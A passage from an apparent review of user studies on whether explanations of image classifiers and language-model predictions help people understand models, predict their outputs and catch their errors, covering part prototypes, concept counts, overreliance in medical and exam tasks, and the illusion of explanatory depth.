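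Participants were asked to imagine someone pointing at the patch and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. According to the instructions, a good patch contains only identifying parts of the subject. The test therefore partly measured plausibility, because participants should have rejected a clear patch of water even if the classifier relied on it.

Another test of ACE gave a much better result. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for the odd one out among image segments, much as in the word-intrusion test for topics. They were right 97% to 99% of the time, but only 56% described a concept with its most common name or a synonym. Segments can clearly belong together without showing a part that people would use to identify the object.

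Parts that are easy to see can also be uninformative about the class. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people about prototypes for ten everyday classes. The participants found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. ProtoTree shares its prototypes between classes, so those on the path to "snowmobile" looked more like parts of an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow. The researchers also noted that a single patch is hard to interpret without its surroundings. In one example, a prototype appeared to show a blackbird's neck, but its closest matches in other photographs included the eyes and beak as well as the neck.

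A more demanding test is whether people can find the part again in a new photograph. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 participants in *DisParQ*. The DisParQ method learns parts without class labels and assigns each image patch to exactly one part. Participants looked at examples of a part, rated how consistent the examples were, and chose which of four regions in a new image showed the same part. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for the prototype method PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method that names its concepts with words.

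Random guessing would give 25% correct answers, so 69% would mean that people knew the answer in about 59% of cases, if they guessed at random in the rest. They also rated DisParQ's parts as the most consistent. These results are good evidence that the parts of newer models are easier to recognise, but participants did not have to predict what a classifier would do with them.

### Judging the match

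Every method in the table did worst on matches. Each participant saw two prototypes, each next to the region it had matched in a new photograph, and chose the pairs that showed similar things. Participants accepted only 43% of matches even for TesNet, and only 35% for ProtoTree, whose prototypes were among the easiest to recognise.

One objection to HIVE was its use of a rating scale, but these low figures don't depend on one. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate the similarity of each match, then compared the ratings with the models' scores. The correlation for ProtoTree was 0.06, which is practically zero. For ProtoPNet it was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). Those p-values are what one would expect from about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result alone would be weak evidence.

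Matches can look wrong without hurting accuracy because the classifier only needs the correct class to match best. A photograph of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the prototypes of other classes. In an extreme case, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal classes with one prototype each, although the matched regions looked very unlike the prototypes. People who assume that a matched region looks like its prototype can therefore misunderstand what the score measures.

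### Getting from the parts to the answer

In the last experiment on the three conditions, participants saw the ten highest-scoring parts for a photograph, each with a number standing for its class and a confidence level relative to the strongest part. They had to use this information to predict the model's output, and they were right 85% to 96% of the time for every method except ProtoPool.

These results are far better than those in HIVE, but the task was easier because people could answer without looking at the pictures. Suppose the three strongest parts all belong to species 17, with confidence levels of 100%, 95% and 90%, and the rest belong to various other species at 50% or less. Anyone can answer "17" from those numbers. The experiment shows that people understand the final addition of scores, but it doesn't show that the pictures helped.

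The researchers also excluded photographs for which the ten parts weren't enough to reproduce the model's decision. This matters most for ProtoPool, which shares each prototype between several classes. Its ten strongest prototypes led to the same decision as all 202 in only 12% of cases, and 100 prototypes did so in 39%. Even on the remaining photographs, people predicted its output less than half the time.

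Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested a related skill by asking people to name a class from its prototypes. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's. They had only ten everyday classes to choose from, so a few clear prototypes could have been enough to reach 98%, even if most of the others were of little use. The test also did not measure whether people could predict the model's output for a particular photograph.

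### Does the evidence come from the part?

An explanation could meet all three conditions and still be unfaithful if the score for the wing came from the water around it. This is a particular risk in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how accurate part-based classifiers remain when they process each part without the rest of the image. On photographs of 200 bird species, the accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. PDiscoFormer, which learns a fixed set of object parts, fell from 88.8% to 55.9%. Some of the loss could occur because the networks had never processed isolated parts. After further training on isolated parts, PDiscoFormer recovered to 85.1%, but ProtoPNet reached only 54.3%.

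A second test covers up one part at a time and measures how much evidence the model still credits to it:

$$\text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n|e_n(x)|}$$

Here $e_n(x)$ is the evidence assigned to part $n$ in image $x$, and $x_{-n}$ is the same image with that part painted over in a uniform colour. Suppose a model assigns 4 points to the wing and 2 to the head. If it still assigns 3 points to the wing when the wing is painted over, and 2 to the head when the head is painted over, the retained evidence is $5/6$, or 83%. If the evidence came from the parts themselves, the result would be close to zero.

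Five earlier part-based classifiers retained 66% to 86%. IsoPartFormer, a classifier built by Tomczyk and colleagues, retained 5.9%. It computes the evidence for each part from that part alone, and the evidence for each pair of parts from those two alone. A version of the same model with the usual exchange of information between patches retained 86.0%, so the exchange accounts for the difference. IsoPartFormer's stated contributions also predicted the effect of removing a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. It classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, so a classifier can be faithful in this way without losing much accuracy.

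It is less clear how much this helps people. In a pilot study with 33 participants, Tomczyk and colleagues used tasks modelled on HIVE.

| Method | True class chosen from four | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |

IsoPartFormer scored highest on both measures, but the researchers report a significant difference only from PDiscoFormer. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, which would give each difference a standard error of about 7 points. When people predicted the model's answer, IsoPartFormer's 5-point lead over ProtoViT (another part-prototype classifier) could easily be due to chance. Even with explanations designed to be faithful, people wrongly predicted the model's answer nearly half the time.

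### How many parts or concepts can people use?

A trained ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes. Concept-based explanations describe a prediction through named features, or concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", and some use more than a thousand of them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that explains "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, beginning with 4.2 points for a bed and minus 1.5 for a coffee table.

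In one study, 125 crowd workers saw photographs of scenes and explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts were present, and the interface used their marks to calculate scores for four possible classes. Another group saw ten example photographs for each class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
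| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the class with the highest calculated score matched the model's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would give the model's answer, so every error in these groups came from marking concepts wrongly. People who saw example photographs did almost as well as those who used eight concepts, and took much less time. If the four groups were about the same size, the 4.8-point difference between these two has a standard error of about 7 points.

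Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Most participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64, even though the larger sets described the model more accurately. But the accuracy of participants' predictions hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, so the recommendation is based on effort, recognition and preference rather than on a drop in accuracy.

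Some newer methods stay within this range. DisParQ uses at most 16 parts per image. Pardyl and colleagues found that removing the four most important parts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total drop in the predicted class's score.

### Are parts and concepts better than plain examples?

The small difference between concepts and example photographs raises the question of whether people need the explanation at all. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 participants, 192 of whom passed the final quality checks. The study used computer-generated animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Nobody could know these animals beforehand, and the researchers could measure what the classifier relied on by changing one feature at a time.

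The classifier depended mostly on the legs, but also on the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. Participants judged whether each of these features, the background and the animal's posture were relevant to the classifier. They used one of three displays:

- plain images, sorted into five columns from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy";
- concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, each with example images and highlighted regions;
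- counterfactual images, which gradually change an animal so that the classifier's output changes.

| Display | All features | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |

People who saw concepts did worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. About 81% of them thought the background was relevant, and 68% thought the colour was not. Their comments help explain this. Many expected the display to highlight all of a relevant feature and nothing else, but it often highlighted the whole animal. An outline around an animal can't show whether its colour, shape or posture mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels.

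Part prototypes have the same limitation, since a rectangle around a wing doesn't separate the wing's colour from its texture. But the study didn't test part prototypes, and its concepts were only weakly correlated with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34), so a better set of concepts might have done better. The counterfactual images made the effect of colour easier to find, although their overall advantage over plain images wasn't significant. They also changed the background slightly, which led some people to think the background mattered.

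People may not object when a model relies on a questionable feature, even if a display makes that feature easy to see. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, together with a simulated AI's decision on whether the situation was dangerous. The explanation consisted of five other photographs that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI relied on the background, which is irrelevant to the danger.

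Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings when the person's distance from the tracks was the same in all five photographs (60.1, compared with 48.5 when it varied). The same was true of the person's direction (58.4 and 50.2) and action (57.4 and 51.2). Keeping the background the same made no significant difference (55.0 and 53.6). Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the distance varied, participants on average gave higher ratings to explanations with the same background.

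A training video had warned participants that explanation images could be too similar, and that this might mean the AI would fail in other situations. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether each feature mattered for danger, rather than what its repetition implied about the AI. The participants were not railway or AI experts. The study also recorded only their ratings, so some may have noticed the repeated background without lowering their score. Repetition would usually be harder to spot with a real classifier, where the explanation might show only rural scenes or only sunny days, but never the same place twice.

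## Do explanations help people notice when the model is wrong?

People who make decisions with a model's help can usually see its output, so they need to know when to reject it rather than how to predict it. In most experiments, explanations made people accept the model's outputs more often, including the wrong ones, and had little effect on how many of their decisions were correct. A few experiments found a clear benefit, mainly where people knew enough to check the explanation.

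### How an average can hide overreliance

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one, so a person decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The table gives invented results for one group that sees only the model's answers and three groups that also see explanations, each of a different kind.

| What the group sees | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
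|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 8 | 60 + 12 = 72 |
| Answer and explanation A | 68 | 16 | 68 + 4 = 72 |
| Answer and explanation B | 72 | 14 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Answer and explanation C | 68 | 4 | 68 + 16 = 84 |

People who see explanation A accept twice as many wrong answers, but they also accept eight more right answers. These effects cancel out, so accuracy stays at 72.

Explanation B raises accuracy by six points, but it also raises overreliance, from 8 wrong answers accepted to 14. People become more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80 correct decisions, more than people make with explanation B. Only explanation C helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

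One way to separate these cases is to subtract the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers. The difference is 35 percentage points for the group that sees only the answers (75% minus 40%), 5 for explanation A, 20 for B and 65 for C.

Whether explanation B raises or lowers accuracy depends on the model. If the model is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then

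$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

If the model were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 67.5% with the answer only and 60% with explanation B. The explanation would now lower accuracy, even though people respond to it exactly as before.

An experiment also needs a comparison group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. If people with no help get 60 questions right, those who see explanation B appear to gain 18 points, but 12 of those points come from seeing the prediction alone. The HIVE experiments on image classifiers, which also found overreliance, had no prediction-only group.

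*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reported this kind of overreliance early on. Explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was correct, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

### Exam problems, incomes and school results

Palod and colleagues tested current kinds of explanation on answers that people could not easily check. Their participants had finished secondary school and had some knowledge of science. Each saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group had 25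 people.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

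(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, since half of the answers were right.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The table supports this only in part. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, but of right answers by 14. The balance was even more favourable for the full reasoning. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%).

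The accuracy differences are also small for the size of the study. With about 200 judgements per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, even if we ignore that each person made eight of the judgements. So the experiment can't distinguish a small benefit from none. The group that saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but had the same overall accuracy as the group that saw the full reasoning.

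*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 320 people. Half read short descriptions of adults and judged whether each earned more than a certain income. The other half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right on roughly 70% of such cases. Some saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word to encourage them to read it.

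The explanations did not significantly change decision accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive style did not make people follow the prediction more often than the neutral style did, perhaps because they found it unconvincing.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. Participants learned after each of their 20 decisions whether they had been correct, so they could have noticed that a convincing text can accompany a wrong prediction.

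If people accept the model's right and wrong predictions more often by the same amount, their decisions should still improve a little when the model is right 70% of the time. If both acceptance rates rose by 5 percentage points, accuracy would rise by $0.7\times 5-0.3\times 5=2$ points. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small, so its null result for accuracy is compatible with a small benefit or a small loss.

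### Skin images, judged by lay people and by doctors

The effect of an explanation may depend on how much the reader already knows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. A Digital Health Insights article on the published version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), reports the same main figures as the 2025 paper.

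In the lay study, 623 people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on 10 of them. One group saw only its prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same label, or a free-text explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Everyone judged each photograph both with and without the AI's help. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with the AI's help.

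| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same and a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same and a free-text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Judged by the last column alone, free-text explanations were the best choice. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. The average still rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, the advantage would disappear for an AI with accuracy $p$ such that

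$$4.8\,p=6.5\,(1-p),\qquad p\approx 0.58$$

People might become more careful with an AI that was wrong that often. But the free-text explanations in this study worked like explanation B in the invented example, in that accuracy went up while overreliance got worse. The overall differences between the four displays were not significant. The extra harm from free-text explanations when the AI was wrong was only just significant (p = 0.035).

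GPT-4V wrote each explanation to support a prediction the classifier had already made. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely mentioned features that weren't there, and more often interpreted an ambiguous feature in favour of the prediction. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, a recognised warning sign. A lay reader can see the asymmetry but has no way of knowing that some harmless moles have it too.

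The physicians had a harder task. For each of 12 images, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Without help, 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct. This share rose by 25.8 points when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw a free-text explanation. The difference of −8.1 points has a confidence interval from −20.7 to 4.4, so the study gives no evidence that the explanations helped physicians, but it doesn't establish that they did harm.

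Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they used, which Xu and colleagues see as resilience. In an interview for Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggested that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible but hard to confirm. The physicians got only about one diagnosis in nine right to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who copies a wrong diagnosis from the AI also scores the same as one who rejects it and types a different wrong diagnosis.

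Better evidence for the role of training comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed more of the students than of the physicians as "deferential", meaning they were never right on an image where the AI was wrong. But this measure has the same weakness, because people who rejected the AI's diagnosis but didn't know the right one also count as deferential. So some of the difference could reflect knowledge of skin diseases rather than willingness to overrule the AI.

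Physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with free-text explanations than without any AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). This could be a benefit even if their diagnoses are no better, because it is useful in medicine to know when one is likely to be wrong.

### When a wrong prediction comes with a good explanation

In the skin study, the mole really was asymmetrical, but the diagnosis was wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) studied such mismatches directly, with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

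Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a free-text explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI, but the same classifier made all the predictions. The free-text explanations came from a predict-then-explain model trained on radiologists' reports.

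Three experienced radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for medical accuracy, not faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations.

| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less accurate | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more accurate | Misleading | Convincing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanation helped clinicians see the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly. Participants were more likely to agree with the AI when they saw this explanation than when they saw the suggestion alone.

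None of the displays differed significantly from the others when averaged over all cases, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a free-text explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the free-text explanation was misleading, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

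The same readiness to agree helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. In these cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with a free-text explanation than with a heatmap. They seem to have been less sensitive to the quality of sentences than of heatmaps, so a poor sentence made them doubt the correct suggestion less.

Showing both kinds of explanation worked best when their accuracy matched that of the suggestion (the revealing and convincing cases). Clinicians' accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with the suggestion alone. In the other cases, the combination lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, just short of significance (p = 0.06). Clinicians can't tell in advance which kind of case they have, so they can't use these results to decide when to read the explanation.

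They do suggest that an explanation can expose errors only if it gets noticeably worse when the prediction is wrong. A generator that has learned to justify any finding it receives will tend not to meet this condition, and the better it writes, the less its text helps people tell a wrong finding from a right one.

Even an accurate account of the model's reasons can give false reassurance. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use from earlier weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A method called SHAP divided each forecast into contributions from these inputs, and a language model turned the contributions into a short text. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people.

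In the most revealing of five tests, the researchers corrupted the earlier weeks' figures so that consumption looked too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. The texts correctly described how the corrupted figures had led to the forecasts, but presented the figures as if they made sense. All readers received the figures, the SHAP contributions and the model's general accuracy, but only some received the text.

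| | Judged correctly without the text | Judged correctly with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasts, labelled reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts, labelled unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The text made readers more likely to answer "reliable" in both cases. With mostly ordinary inputs, it would appear harmless or even useful. For example, if 95 of 100 forecasts were ordinary and 5 were corrupted, the readers' overall accuracy would rise from about 92% to 94%, but they would catch half as many of the corrupted forecasts.

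In the other four tests, the texts had no significant effect on accuracy. One of these tests included texts that the language model had written for a different forecast, and readers were about as accurate and confident with them as with the real ones. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be misled even more easily, but only an experiment with people could show that.

### Explanations compared with stated probabilities

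Stating the model's uncertainty plainly might help people notice errors that a fluent explanation could hide. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on visual puzzles in which people choose which of eight pictures completes a pattern. People who reject a wrong prediction must still find the right answer among the other seven pictures, so the study measured error recovery, the share of wrong predictions that people replaced with the right answer.

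Each group had 20 students, and each student solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six. Students who saw a free-text explanation recovered from 16.2% of the wrong predictions, while those who saw the model's probability for each of the eight options recovered from 37.5%. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppress recovery and reported a significant difference between the conditions (p < 0.001).

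A revised version, titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives the same two percentages, which correspond to 13 and 30 of 80 answers. It no longer finds a significant difference in recovery across the conditions (p = 0.055). There may still be a real effect, but the experiment doesn't establish one.

The original analysis also had problems. It reported the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so at least one was probably wrong. It also counted a computer rule that chose between the model's answer and the student's as a sixth condition, although the rule reused the answers of the students who saw probabilities. The revised version no longer treats it as a separate group.

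Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups saw different models as well as different kinds of support. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and described its own predictions. The probabilities came from DCNet, an image network trained on this type of puzzle. Cohen and colleagues also selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition to get six right predictions and four wrong ones, so one group's puzzles may have been harder.

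The gains are smaller when compared with showing the prediction alone. Students were right on 24.6% of the puzzles without help and on 53.5% with only the prediction. They were right on 57.0% with free-text explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, but neither gain over the prediction alone was significant. Students with explanations scored 32 points higher than those without help, but the prediction itself accounts for 29 of those points, so an evaluation without a prediction-only group would have overstated the benefit of explanations.

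In an earlier experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the puzzle, then the AI's prediction, then an explanation, which allows a direct comparison within each student. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation.

The researchers also analysed the 206 cases in which a student had at first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct student answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. With so few students, the explanations could still have had a modest effect in either direction, but the results suggest that most of the change in people's answers happens when they see the prediction, before they read the explanation.

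### Where explanations did help

Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit on a different task. They gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question asked the students to analyse a short written argument. ChatGPT-5 predicted the answers and was again right on six of the ten.

| What students saw | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
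|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When students saw the model's explanations, they accepted more right predictions and corrected more wrong ones, as with explanation C in the invented example. They were 24 points more accurate than with the prediction alone and 12.5 points more accurate than the model, so they can't have just followed it.

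One likely reason is that the students could check the explanations. An LSAT question contains everything needed to judge its argument, whereas someone reading a description of a mole also needs to know what harmless moles look like. ChatGPT-5 had also been prompted to comment on all four options, so when it was wrong, a student could compare its case for the wrong option with its comments on the right one.

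The probabilities, by contrast, were of little use here because ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high probability even when the answer was wrong. DCNet's probabilities for the visual puzzles were often spread over several options, which may have led students to look again. Like an explanation, a stated probability can help people notice errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong.

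The size of the benefit is uncertain because only four of the ten questions had wrong predictions, so one or two unusually clear explanations could account for much of the improvement in recovery. The visual and verbal experiments also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which difference between the experiments was responsible. Still, the gain of 24 points is much larger than any in the experiments on skin images or X-rays.

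Explanations can also help specialists in their own field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for individual signs of melanoma and predicts the disease if it finds at least two. It lists these signs in words and outlines them in the image, so a doctor can check each one. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared the accuracy of 76 dermatologists when they saw only the AI's prediction and when they also saw such explanations. The explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, by 2.8 points (p = 0.013).

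More experienced dermatologists did not improve more than others. The improvement is small but useful, and measured against the right baseline. But it is an average, so we can't tell from it whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's mistakes or only accepted more of its correct diagnoses.

Published studies in medical imaging seem more favourable overall than the experiments above. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that explicitly assessed how explanations affected clinicians' decisions: 23 reported a positive effect, 6 a mixed one, 4 none and 1 a negative one. These counts don't show how large the effects were or how much of each came from the prediction itself. Only six studies explicitly assessed safety, and their results were less favourable: two were positive, two negative, one mixed and one showed no effect.

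## Does feeling that one understands match measured understanding?

Many studies of explanations ask participants how well they understood instead of testing what they learned, and the answers are usually favourable. Studies that collected both ratings and test scores have found little connection between the two. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students' ratings didn't predict their accuracy, and Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

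### Rating, explaining and rating again

People also misjudge their understanding of things far simpler than neural networks. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
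2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of what causes what.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies totalling 607 people.

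One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, someone who uses a zip every day may rate their understanding of it highly because they know how to use it.

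The fall in ratings is not a precise measure of ignorance either. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. It also takes a test to show which of the two ratings was closer to the truth.

The illusion matters here because someone may follow every word of an explanation of a model without being able to use it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people without technical training explanations from SHAP, the method behind the texts about electricity forecasts. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants thought they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

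*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, reports that AI explanations increased the illusion of understanding. The study was about information from chatbots in general, not explanations of a model's predictions.

### Adding text to explanation graphics

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether adding text makes explanation graphics seem clearer. The 128 participants saw seven graphics, including a heatmap of a circuit board and a chart of what raised one patient's predicted risk of death. Everyone saw each graphic both alone and with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. The text described the type of graphic, how to read it and what it showed in the particular case.

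After each graphic, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

| Rating | Graphic alone | Graphic and text | Average change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

(The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' changes.)

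Perceived understanding rose for all seven graphics. The gains were slightly larger in an earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by the older GPT-4o. The effect on ratings is therefore fairly well established, but participants didn't have to predict an output or find an error. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results could mean the text improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it.

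Two details make it hard to choose between these readings. Participants had much more to read on pages with text but spent only about 5% longer on them, a difference that wasn't significant. They may have skimmed the text or looked less closely at the graphic. The statement "I understand how the model works" is also as ambiguous as the question about the speaker, since someone could agree after learning only what the model is for.

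Some of the text was closer to a recommendation than an explanation. The text for the circuit board ended with an earlier study's finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model finds defects. Perceived understanding also rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points.

In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points). People may have trusted the model more because they understood it better, but each person gave both ratings on the same page, so a better overall impression would produce the same pattern.

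### Lay readers and doctors

In a very small study, *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) compared the responses of five lay people and two doctors to SHAP graphics for a model that predicted liver disease from blood tests. Participants saw the graphics alone, with a generic text by ChatGPT, and with a text that also drew on descriptions of the blood tests and the model's purpose. They rated statements about how understandable each version was on a scale from 1 to 5.

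| Readers | Graphic alone | With generic text | With contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

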